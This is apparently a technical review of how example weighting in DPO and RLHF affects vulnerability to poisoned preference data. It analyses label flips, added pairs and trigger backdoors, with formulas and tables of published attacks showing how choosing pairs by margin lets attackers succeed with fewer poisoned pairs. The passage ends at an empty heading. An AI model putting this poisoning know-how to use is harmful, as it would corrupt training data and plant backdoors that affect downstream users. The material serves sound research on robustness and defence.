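# How example weighting schemes change vulnerability to poisoned preference pairs

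## Preference pairs, training losses and kinds of corruption

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards answers that people judge to be better. It follows pre-training, where the model learns to predict text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate sample answers. The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

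Some preference labels are wrong. An annotator may misread a response, or someone may swap labels to change the trained model. How much a wrong label changes the model depends partly on the weight the training method gives the pair, and methods differ considerably in how they set it.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example of a pair in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date, and the other suggests saying that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The annotator marks the polite response as chosen. A flipped pair contains the same text with the two labels swapped, and training on it pushes the model towards the curt answer. Detecting the swap requires comparing the pair with other pairs or with an outside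 judge of quality.

### From rewards to probabilities

To learn from such labels, a training method needs an account of how they arise. Nearly all methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). Zeng and colleagues derive it from the idea of random utility: the annotator perceives each reward with some random noise added and picks whichever noisy value is larger. If the noise terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of preferring response A to response B is

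P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to the reward of every response doesn't change the probabilities.

The model allows for honest disagreement. When the reward gap is 1, it predicts that careful annotators will still pick the lower-reward response about 27% of the time. A flip is a swap in addition to this expected disagreement. Some researchers multiply the reward difference by a reliability number for each annotator, as Liu and colleagues describe. At zero, the annotator chooses at random, and at high values the labels follow the rewards closely. A single number per annotator is crude, since the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable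 on others. It would be an especially poor fit for an attacker who labelled honestly on every subject but one.

### Two training routes

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that assigns a score r to any prompt and response, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs. They then generate responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise its average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference model.

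Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model, the best model for a reward r satisfies

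π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is very expensive to compute, because it sums over all possible responses, but the two responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels from their difference. What remains is the implicit margin:

m = β · [log(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − log(π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x))].

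Replacing the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula with the margin m and taking the negative log gives the DPO loss for one pair, −log σ(m). The margin is positive when training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected response.

If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected response by 5, then m = 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss is about 0.31. Swapping the labels changes m to −1 and raises the loss to about 1.31. The increase is exactly m, as it is for any margin. A flipped pair therefore stands out in the loss only once the model has learned a margin on it. At the start of training, the model is a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero and both clean and flipped pairs have a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

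In RLHF, a corrupted pair distorts the reward model, which then affects the language model through the scores it gives to other responses. In DPO, the pair affects the language model directly.

### Example weights

An example weight is a number that multiplies the loss of one pair during training. Each training step moves the model's parameters by a sum of contributions, one from each pair. A contribution has a gradient direction, the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and a gradient coefficient, which sets how strongly the pair moves the parameters in that direction. The coefficient combines the explicit weight with the slope of the loss, so it varies between pairs even when every explicit weight is one. Rafailov and colleagues describe plain DPO as already containing a "dynamic, per-example importance weight".

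The most important property of a weight for poisoning is its source, because the source determines who can change it. Many schemes compute the weight from the observed label or the current loss. Swapping the labels turns m into −m, so a weight computed from m changes too. Depending on the function, the scheme can discount or magnify a flipped pair. This is useful only if the model has learned the right answer to that pair from the rest of the data.

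Other schemes compute the weight from outside scores, such as those from a separate reward model or human raters. The reward margin is the difference between the scores of the two responses. If a scheme uses the signed margin, chosen minus rejected, a flip reverses the sign, which can reveal the flipped pair. If it uses only the size of the margin, a flip doesn't change the weight. In both cases, the protection depends on the accuracy of the scores, and a reward model trained on the same poisoned pairs may share their errors.

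A weight can also be independent of the label. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) weight each pair by how much swapping its label could change the gradient. In the simplified models they analyse, this depends on the distance between the numerical representations of the two responses, which is the same whichever response is labelled "chosen". An attacker who controls only labels therefore cannot alter these weights, but one who writes responses can.

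Finally, a scheme can weight the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) within a pair. The log-probability a language model gives a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit margin is also a sum over tokens, and a method may count some of them more than others. Two pairs with equal example weights can then affect the model quite differently.

### Kinds of corruption

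Random flips affect pairs at random, regardless of their content. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) describes them in the usual way, as a mixture in which a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from the clean distribution and a fraction ε from a distribution of flipped pairs, with ε below one half. If flips are uniform and ε reaches one half, the labels carry no information.

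Targeted flips are label swaps that an attacker picks for their effect on training. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study a malicious annotator who receives a prompt and two responses and can change only the label. They regard this as arguably the most realistic case. Their analysis also assumes access to the labelled dataset, which the attacker needs in order to choose flips well. An attacker can also select pairs simply by topic. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that reverses all or some of the labels on one topic, so that the reward model learns wrong preferences on that topic.

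*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who adds pairs to a public preference dataset but doesn't control how developers later use it. The attacker takes existing prompts and supplies new responses that, for instance, praise a certain company. Such a pair need not be mislabeled in the ordinary sense, because the planted response may be as good as the one it is paired with. In that case, correcting labels would not repair the dataset. In the theoretical analysis in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who adds pairs can also make the two responses differ in any chosen direction of the model's feature space, which an attacker who only flips labels cannot do.

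A backdoor is bad behaviour that the model learns to show only when a certain trigger is in the prompt. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) distinguish backdoor attacks from other label attacks. Both swap labels, but a backdoor attack also changes the prompt. They consider backdoor attacks less practical because many annotators cannot edit prompts. However, in the setting of *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), annotators write their own prompts and label two responses generated by a model, so the attacker controls prompts and labels but not responses.

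| Kind of corruption | Who selects the pairs | Labels | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Chance | Some swapped | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Targeted flips | Attacker | Set by attacker | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Added pairs | Attacker | Set by attacker | Existing or new | At least one from attacker |
| Backdoor through annotation | Attacker | Set by attacker | Contain the trigger | Usually from a model |

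### Influence and poison share

Two quantities help to compare how weighting schemes respond to these kinds of corruption. Influence is how far the trained parameters move when a little contamination enters the data. Call the parameters that training reaches on clean data θ*, and those that it reaches with a contaminated fraction ε, θ*(ε). Fujisawa and colleagues define influence as the rate at which θ*(ε) changes with ε, measured at ε = 0. At θ* the average gradient of the clean pairs is zero, so only the contaminating pairs push the parameters away, and for small ε

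θ*(ε) − θ* ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · g.

Here g is the average loss gradient of the contaminating pairs at θ*, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which measures how strongly the clean data constrain the parameters. A scheme that shrinks the gradient coefficient of a flipped pair shrinks both g and the influence. The formula assumes that the loss has a well-defined minimum at θ* and that ε is tiny. Real preference data can contain a large share of wrong labels, so influence is better for ranking loss functions than for predicting the damage to a particular model.

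Poison share, the fraction of the summed gradient coefficients that comes from poisoned pairs, is cruder and easier to calculate. If 10 of 1,000 pairs are poisoned and all coefficients are equal, the poison share is 1%. If the scheme gives poisoned pairs a coefficient of 0.9 and clean pairs 0.3, the share is 9/(9 + 297), or 2.9%. If it instead cuts the poisoned coefficient to 0.03, the share falls to 0.1%. The calculation treats the gradient vectors that the coefficients multiply as equally long and ignores their directions. Two attacks with the same poison share can therefore differ greatly in effect if the poisoned pairs' gradients reinforce each other in one attack and oppose each other in the other.

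### Why chosen flips are harder to survive

Uniform random flips weaken the preference signal without reversing it. If honest annotators prefer the better response with probability p, and a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the observed probability is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.68. The better response is still preferred on average on every subject, and a method that is given ε can correct for the weakening.

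An attacker can concentrate the same number of flips where they reverse the signal. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs concern one topic and the attacker flips 160 of them. The flip rate in the whole dataset is 1.6%, and a correction tuned to that rate hardly changes the training. Within the topic, the flip rate is 80%, and the better response now wins only 32% of its comparisons. A loss-dependent weight may even help the attacker, because a model that has learned the reversed preference will have a high loss on the 40 unflipped pairs.

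The direction of the corruption matters as much as its concentration. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse DPO for log-linear policies, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that flipping one pair changes the gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, a fixed vector that does not depend on the current parameters. The attacker therefore needs to find a small set of pairs whose vectors sum to the shift that would make training produce a target policy. A hundred vectors of length one that point in unrelated directions have a sum of length about 10, while a hundred aligned ones have a sum of length 100. Randomly selected flips share a component that opposes the overall pattern in the clean data, but much of the rest of their effect cancels out. In full language models, the shift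 from a flip changes with the parameters, so an attacker cannot calculate it just once, and the theorem helps explain the mechanism more than it predicts the results of an attack.

The attacker often has many sets of flips to choose from. Kusaka and colleagues show that different patterns of labels can produce the same reward model when its features are fixed and far fewer than the pairs, and they use this to find the pattern with the fewest flips. An attacker who knew the weighting scheme could instead favour flipping pairs that the scheme leaves at full weight. Backdoors get round loss-dependent weights differently. Clean prompts do not contain the trigger, so the clean pairs need not contradict the poisoned ones, and a flexible model can fit both. The margin on the poisoned pairs then turns positive, and their loss looks like that of any well-learned pair.

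For these reasons, a guarantee against random flips, which averages over the possible sets of swapped labels, gives little information about the worst set. In their work on defences, Yang and colleagues instead seek a bound that holds for every set of at most K flips. They say that earlier research on robust DPO and RLHF dealt mainly with random noise and shifts in the distribution of preferences.

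## The weight that standard DPO already gives a flipped pair

In plain DPO, each pair's gradient is scaled by a coefficient between 0 and 1, which grows as the model's implicit reward for the rejected response rises relative to the chosen one. Once the model has learned something from the clean data, it usually assigns the higher reward to the rejected response in a flipped pair, so flipped pairs tend to get larger coefficients.

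### The coefficient σ(−m)

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The reference model does not change during training, so the margin m depends on the trained parameters only through the log-probabilities of the two responses. The chain rule then gives

gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−m) · d, where d = ∇ log π(chosen|x) − ∇ log π(rejected|x).

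∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to all the parameters, and d is the pair's gradient direction. A training step goes against the loss gradient, so it moves the parameters along d. Since β is the same for every pair, pairs differ in their effect on the parameters only through d and the gradient coefficient σ(−m).

The coefficient is also the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label under the Bradley-Terry model. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.953 at a margin of −3. Swapping the labels of a pair turns m into −m and d into −d. A pair that the model had learned well therefore goes from having little effect on training to pushing the model in the wrong direction with nearly full weight.

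This is useful on clean data because pairs contribute less to the update as the model learns them, so the update comes mostly from pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the coefficient could make the language model degenerate. A likely reason is that every pair then keeps the same weight however well the model has learned it, so nothing stops the rejected responses from becoming ever less probable.

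DPO's weighting assumes that the label is right. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this risky because a model that correctly prefers the other response gives a mislabeled pair more weight. The paper considers only random flips. It also shows that a half-trained model has trouble telling flipped pairs from clean ones by their loss. If 30% of labels are flipped and annotators prefer the better response 60% of the time, a clean pair is guaranteed a lower loss than a flipped one only when the model's preference probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. A pair may also have a large weight because it is difficult or because the annotator honestly holds a minority view.

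### One flipped pair in a hundred

Suppose one of 100 preference pairs is flipped, and training has brought the true margin, measured towards the response that is really better, to 3 on every pair. This includes the flipped pair, because the model has learned from the other 99 which response in that pair is better. Each clean pair has a coefficient of 0.047, for a total of 4.70 across all 99. The flipped pair has a margin of −3 under its recorded label, so its coefficient is 0.953. Its poison share is 0.953/(4.70 + 0.953), or about 17%, although it is 1% of the data.

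| True margin | Coefficient of each clean pair | Coefficient of the flipped pair | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 60% |

At margin m, a flipped pair's coefficient is σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m times a clean pair's. If a fraction ε of the pairs is flipped, the flipped pairs therefore contribute εe^m/(1 − ε + εe^m) of the total weight. With 10% of pairs flipped and a margin of 3, that share is 69%.

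The flipped pair's share grows mostly because the clean pairs' coefficients shrink. Between margins of 0 and 3, the flipped pair's coefficient doesn't quite double, while each clean pair's coefficient drops to less than a tenth of its starting value. The sum over all 100 pairs drops from 50 to 5.6, so the flipped pair has a larger share of a much smaller update. Under plain gradient descent, the late steps would be short and the larger share would matter less than it seems. But many developers use adaptive optimizers. RMSprop, which Pathmanathan and colleagues used in their attacks on DPO, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. This restores much of the lost step length, so the share better indicates the flipped pair's effect.

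The 17% figure rests on several simplifications. Like any poison share, it ignores differences in gradient length, and long responses may well have longer gradients. It also assumes that all clean pairs have the same margin. If half of them were at 1 and half at 5, the average would still be 3, but the poorly learned half would keep larger weights and the poison share would fall to about 6.5%. Real datasets are probably closer to this second case, because they contain many pairs whose two responses are nearly equally good. The calculation also covers the whole dataset, while training uses small batches. The flipped pair's share would be 57% in a batch of 16 that contains it and zero in every other batch.

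### As the model fits the pair

The example also assumes that the model has not yet fitted the flipped pair. Suppose the model starts to fit it while the clean pairs stay at a margin of 3. When the flipped pair's margin under its recorded label rises from −3 to 0, its coefficient is 0.5 and its poison share is 9.6%. When that margin reaches 3, its coefficient equals a clean pair's and its share is back to 1%, but by then the model prefers the wrong response. A low coefficient late in training can therefore mean that the flipped pair has already had its effect, which measuring poison share only at the end would miss.

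How far the model can fit the flipped pair depends on what that pair has in common with the others. If all 100 pairs were copies of the same comparison, the model could not learn the flipped one separately. The 99 clean pairs and the flipped pair would balance where 99σ(−m) = σ(m), at a true margin of log 99, or about 4.6. The flipped pair would then have half of the summed coefficients, which is only enough to stop the margin from growing. Its 60% share at a margin of 5 could not last, because it would push the margin back down.

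Liang and colleagues prove more generally that, when flips are random, the ideal DPO solution reproduces the weakened preference probabilities described in the previous section.

A backdoor meets no such resistance, because the clean pairs do not contain its trigger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs and trained two models with DPO for one pass over the data. Afterwards, both models gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the other response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. This measure leaves out the reference model, so the attacker's response may already have had the higher probability on some of those pairs before training. The attack had only limited success on new prompts. One explanation the paper suggests is that DPO raises the probability of the attacker's response relative to the other one and need not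 make it likely in absolute terms.

### The constant shift from a flip

Poison share compares a flipped pair with the rest of the data. Flip impact is the size of the change in the gradient when one label is swapped. Unlike poison share, it does not depend on the margin in the log-linear case.

In a log-linear policy, d is simply the difference v between the fixed feature vectors of the chosen and the rejected response. With the correct label, the pair's gradient is −βσ(−m)v. With the labels swapped, it is +βσ(m)v. Subtracting the first from the second gives

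β[σ(m) + σ(−m)]v = βv,

since σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to one. This is the identity of Yang and colleagues on which the attacks in the previous section rely. At a margin of 0, the flip removes a correct pull of 0.5 and adds a wrong pull of 0.5. At a margin of 3, it removes 0.047 and adds 0.953. The model's confidence changes how the damage divides between the lost pull and the added one, and the total stays the same.

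Flip impact is therefore β times the length of v. In their paper on defences, Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no feature vector is longer than 1. The difference v then has a length of at most 2, so one flip can change the summed gradient by at most 2β. In a dataset of N pairs, K flips can change the average gradient by at most 2βK/N, whichever pairs the attacker picks. Because flip impact does not depend on the label, a developer can compute it for each pair before training, and the defences that trim or downweight pairs by flip impact rely on this.

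The identity holds in a weaker form beyond log-linear policies. Yang and colleagues show that a flip changes the gradient by exactly βd for any differentiable model. In a neural network, however, computing d takes a separate backward pass for each pair, and flip impacts computed before training may be out of date a few hundred steps later. Similarly, if the reward model in RLHF is a weighted sum of fixed features, a flip changes the gradient of its loss by the feature difference, without the factor β. The effect on the language model depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

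A bounded change in the gradient can still produce a large change in the trained model, because how far the parameters move also depends on how strongly the clean data constrain them.

### Influence that is bounded but does not fade

The influence formula in the previous section combines both factors. Fujisawa and colleagues examine how a flipped pair's influence changes as its true margin goes to infinity, meaning that the model contradicts the flipped label ever more strongly.

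For plain DPO, the flipped pair's coefficient σ(m) then approaches 1. If the gradient of any response's log-probability has length at most C, the direction d has length at most 2C. If the curvature of the clean loss is also at least some positive number L′, the influence stays below 2C/L′. The influence is therefore bounded for DPO, whereas Fujisawa and colleagues classify IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, as unbounded.

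They also conclude that the influence of flipped pairs under plain DPO does not fade to zero. Their published proof derives only the upper bound, which is compatible with a limit of zero, but the conclusion follows from the coefficient. As the coefficient approaches 1, the flipped pairs keep nearly full weight, so their influence can vanish only if their gradient directions shrink or cancel each other. Neither happens for a single flipped pair with a stable direction. Plain DPO keeps weighting such a pair heavily however clear it becomes that the label is wrong, whereas a redescending loss reduces the pair's weight toward zero.

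The bound is less reassuring than it may seem because L′ depends on the model as well as the data. A pair contributes to the curvature in proportion to σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.045 at 3 and 0.0066 at 5. As the model learns the clean pairs, their margins grow and they contribute less curvature, so a given wrong gradient can move the parameters further. This growth in the clean margins also raises the poison share in the 100-pair example. Yang and colleagues face the same problem in their guarantees for log-linear policies, where the possible damage is the gradient error divided by a curvature constant. They assume that training stays within a bounded region, which keeps the constant above zero, but note that it can still be small.

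Influence analysis assumes that only a tiny fraction of the data is contaminated, so it doesn't cover an attacker who controls several per cent of it, as the attacker does in the experiments on β and epochs.

### Lower β

Pathmanathan and colleagues varied β in a backdoor attack on the open-weight model Llama 2 7B. The attacker poisoned 4% or 5% of the pairs. The poisoning was more effective at lower values of β, which they attribute to the trained model being freer to move away from the reference model.

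β multiplies the gradient of every pair, so a smaller β reduces both the shift from each flip and the clean gradients that an attacker has to overcome. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues remark that an attacker may need more flips to cancel a given gradient when β is smaller, but much of this apparent protection cancels out because the clean gradients are smaller too. An adaptive optimizer such as RMSprop also largely removes any factor that all the gradients share.

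β also appears inside the margin. Suppose that training has moved the log-probability ratios of the two responses apart by 30. With β = 0.1 the margin is 3, and the flipped pair in the 100-pair example has a poison share of 17%. With β = 0.05, the same movement gives a margin of 1.5 and a share of about 4%. At a given distance from the reference model, then, a lower β makes the coefficients more equal and reduces the poison share.

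With a smaller β, though, the model must move further to bring a poisoned pair to the same margin. For a margin of 3, the log-ratios must move apart by 30 if β is 0.1 and by 60 if β is 0.05, and the pair keeps pushing them apart until then. In the closed-form solution behind DPO, the reward enters as exp(r/β). If the poisoned data give the bad response a reward advantage of 1, its odds against the good response rise by a factor of e², about 7, when β is 0.5, and by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, when β is 0.1.

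This probably explains the result on Llama 2, but a lower β amplifies what the model learns from clean pairs in the same way. The experiment shows that the backdoor grew stronger, but not whether the poisoned pairs gained influence relative to the clean ones. How close the model stays to the reference model also depends on the attacker's target policy. Nika and colleagues, who analyse attacks that add pairs to the training data of log-linear policies, find that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than RLHF does, especially when the target policy is far from it. The net effect of β in a particular run also depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps, none of which appear in the coefficient.

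### More epochs

Pathmanathan and colleagues also report that poisoning increased with the number of epochs. The table gives their results for backdoor attacks on a randomly chosen 5% of the pairs, with higher numbers meaning a stronger backdoor. The reward-model score is the difference between a clean reward model's ratings of responses with and without the trigger, and the GPT-4 rating measures how harmful the responses are on a scale of 1 to 5.

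| Model and measure | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 4 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, reward-model score | 2.12 | 2.26 | 3.61 | 4.26 |
| Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rating | 2.93 | 3.20 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Mistral 7B, reward-model score | 1.57 | 2.57 | 3.07 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B, reward-model score | 5.90 | 6.01 | 5.85 | 6.27 |

The reward-model scores of Llama and Mistral roughly double between the second and fifth epochs. Gemma has nearly its full backdoor after two epochs, which is consistent with pairs the model has already learned having little effect on further training. GPT-4's ratings of the Llama responses hardly change, so part of the trend may depend on the judge. When 0.5% of the pairs are poisoned at random, the scores of all three models stay near zero throughout, so training for more epochs does not create a backdoor.

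The results for random flips are more mixed. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests plain DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B with clean labels and at three flip rates, measuring the win rate against a model trained for two epochs on clean labels. After one epoch, plain DPO won 37.8% of comparisons with clean labels and 26.4% at the highest flip rate. After two epochs, it won 50.0% and 34.5%. The second epoch widened the gap between clean and flipped labels from 11.4 to 15.5 points, but stopping after one would have left a worse model even at the highest flip rate, because the model still had much to learn from the correct labels.

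## How few poisoned pairs are enough in RLHF and DPO

In published experiments, attackers have needed from 0.5% to a quarter or more of the preference pairs. Much of this variation comes from the attacker's choices, such as whether to use a trigger and which pairs to poison. DPO and RLHF are about equally vulnerable when the attacker picks pairs at random, and DPO appears more vulnerable only when the attacker can identify the most effective pairs to poison.

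### Early attacks on RLHF

The evidence from 2023 and 2024 comes from models that are now old. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They added a trigger to the prompts of some pairs in Anthropic's public harmlessness dataset and swapped those pairs' labels. They then trained a reward model on the data and used it to train the language model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

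The table shows how often the reward model gave the harmless response the higher score on test prompts containing the trigger. A value below 50% means the model scored the harmful response higher more often than not. The "selected" pairs are those with the largest score gap between the two responses under a reward model trained on clean data.

| Poisoned pairs | 7B, random pairs | 7B, selected pairs | 13B, random pairs |
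|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | – | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | 28.4% |

About 212 poisoned pairs, 0.5% of the data, were enough to reverse the reward model's ranking on most triggered prompts. On prompts without the trigger, the 7B reward model's accuracy stayed at about 74% even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

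The language model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when 5% of the pairs were poisoned, at both model sizes, and grew stronger at 10%. During PPO the language model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker no longer controls any labels. The language model has to produce a harmful response to a triggered prompt before the corrupted score can reinforce it. More poisoned pairs make the reward model's wrong scores more confident and put the trigger in more of the PPO prompts. The second effect requires developers to reuse the same prompts for reward model training and PPO, an assumption Rando and Tramèr call crucial. If developers used fresh prompts for PPO, the trigger would presumably never appear there.

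Two variations succeeded with 3% of the pairs poisoned. In one, the attacker poisoned only conversations about a single harmful topic, and the backdoor had little effect on other topics. In the other, PPO ran for two epochs instead of one. That backdoor was weaker than the one produced by a single epoch with 5% of the pairs poisoned, although the two-epoch run used more poisoned prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts used in training.

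*Best-of-Venom* used no trigger. Baumgärtner and colleagues added pairs that favoured responses mentioning a particular company or group positively or negatively. They added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 pairs to one of about 44,000 (4.6%). They also put the planted responses into the supervised fine-tuning data, where these made up 5.1% and 2.3%. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the language model 11 billion.

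The experiments used Best-of-N training instead of PPO. In each round, the language model writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on those responses. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that the share of responses with the wanted mention was rising and had reached at least 10%. Negative messages were harder to plant than positive ones. In 10 of the 12 attacks with a positive message, the mention appeared in at least 95% of responses.

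Best-of-N can amplify a small initial bias because the reward model can select the planted message if even one candidate contains it. If 1% of the language model's responses contain the message, the chance that at least one of 32 does is 28%. At 5.3%, the chance is 82%. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already produced the message more than 5.3% of the time. The result also depends on the reward model. When they used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned language model's responses, it picked few with the planted message until most of the candidates contained it. They therefore suggest using different sources for the reward model's data and the fine-tuning data.

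### Selecting pairs by margin in DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked DPO with the same kind of backdoor and the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr. They used 42,537 pairs and three models of about 7 billion parameters, with β set to 0.1. They trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

The study compared pairs chosen at random with pairs chosen by a "DPO score". To choose pairs by score, the attacker trains a model with DPO on the clean data, computes the implicit margin m of every pair, and poisons those with the highest margins. Score-based selection requires the whole dataset and a copy of the model that the developer will train, which few annotators would have.

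The table shows the results after five epochs. The GPT-4 rating measures harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward-model score is again how much the trigger changes a clean reward model's rating.

| Model and measure | Selection | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rating | Random | 2.26 | 2.20 | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rating | By margin | 3.42 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.32 |
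| Llama 2 7B, reward-model score | Random | 0.08 | 0.36 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Llama 2 7B, reward-model score | By margin | 2.46 | 2.95 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Mistral 7B, reward-model score | Random | 0.14 | 0.58 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Mistral 7B, reward-model score | By margin | 1.62 | 4.57 | 6.22 | 6.85 |
| Gemma 7B, reward-model score | Random | −0.12 | 1.80 | 5.25 | 6.27 |
| Gemma 7B, reward-model score | By margin | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.98 | 7.23 |

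By GPT-4's ratings, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, selected by margin (about 212 pairs), did as much harm to Llama 2 as poisoning 4% at random (about 1,700 pairs), an eightfold reduction in the number of pairs needed. The reward-model scores suggest a smaller reduction. On Llama 2 and Gemma, about 1% selected by margin matched 4% at random, while on Mistral 1% selected by margin was more effective than 5% at random. The GPT-4 ratings are also noisy. They cover 200 prompts, and random poisoning got a lower rating at 5% than at 4%. A fourfold reduction therefore seems a safer estimate. At 0.1% (about 43 pairs), selection made no clear difference on any model for which Pathmanathan and colleagues report results.

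Ranking pairs by how closely their gradients matched the average gradient worked better than selecting them at random but worse than selecting them by margin. Spreading the selected pairs across different kinds of prompt made no consistent difference.

The best pairs to poison also varied between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, far more than expected by chance, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who didn't know which model the developer would train could therefore lose much of the benefit of selecting pairs.

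### Why a high margin makes a good target

The gradient coefficient partly explains this. Before the model has learned anything about the trigger, it treats a triggered prompt much like the same prompt without it. A pair with a margin of m under its correct label therefore has a coefficient of σ(m) once the attacker swaps the labels. The coefficient is 0.98 for a margin of 4, 0.62 for a margin of 0.5, and only 0.12 for a margin of −2, where the clean model ranks the responses in the opposite order to the original label. By choosing the pairs with the highest margins, the attacker gets those that push the model most strongly towards the harmful response when a trigger is present.

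This cannot be the whole explanation. The coefficient is already 0.5 for a pair on which the model is undecided and never exceeds 1, so better selection can at most double the pull for such pairs.

The rest of the reduction probably comes from which pairs are flipped. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, a reward model trained on clean data agreed with about 73% of the test labels. If the same holds for the training pairs, then in about 27 of 100 pairs flipped at random, the model already preferred the rejected response. Flipping those may train it to behave well when the trigger is present. They would cancel the effect of another 27, leaving the attacker with a net gain of about 46. Selecting pairs by margin avoids these counterproductive flips. Together with the larger coefficients, this could plausibly account for a fourfold reduction in poisoned pairs, though less easily for an eightfold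 one.

Flips without a trigger work differently because they also remove correct labels. As the previous section showed, flipping a pair in a log-linear policy changes the gradient by βv, where v is the feature difference between the two responses, whatever the margin. Selection by margin still helps, because it picks out useful vectors. If θ is the clean model's parameter vector and θ_ref the reference model's, the margin is

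m = β(θ − θ_ref) · v.

Clean training changed the parameters by θ − θ_ref. Flipping a pair pushes them along −v, and the component of that push that reverses the change is proportional to the pair's margin m. Flipping the pairs with the highest margins therefore does the most to undo what the model has learned. In a neural network, this relation holds only approximately, and only near the trained model.

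Attacks without a trigger needed far more data than attacks with one. On Mistral, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping 25% of the pairs, selected by margin, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random leaves no preference signal, so flipping a well-chosen quarter was roughly enough to cancel the training. A quarter of the dataset is more than 10,000 pairs, which they consider impractical. Without a trigger, the flipped pairs compete directly with clean pairs about the same kinds of prompt. Even random poisoning with a trigger was more effective than selected flips without one.

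### Comparing DPO with PPO

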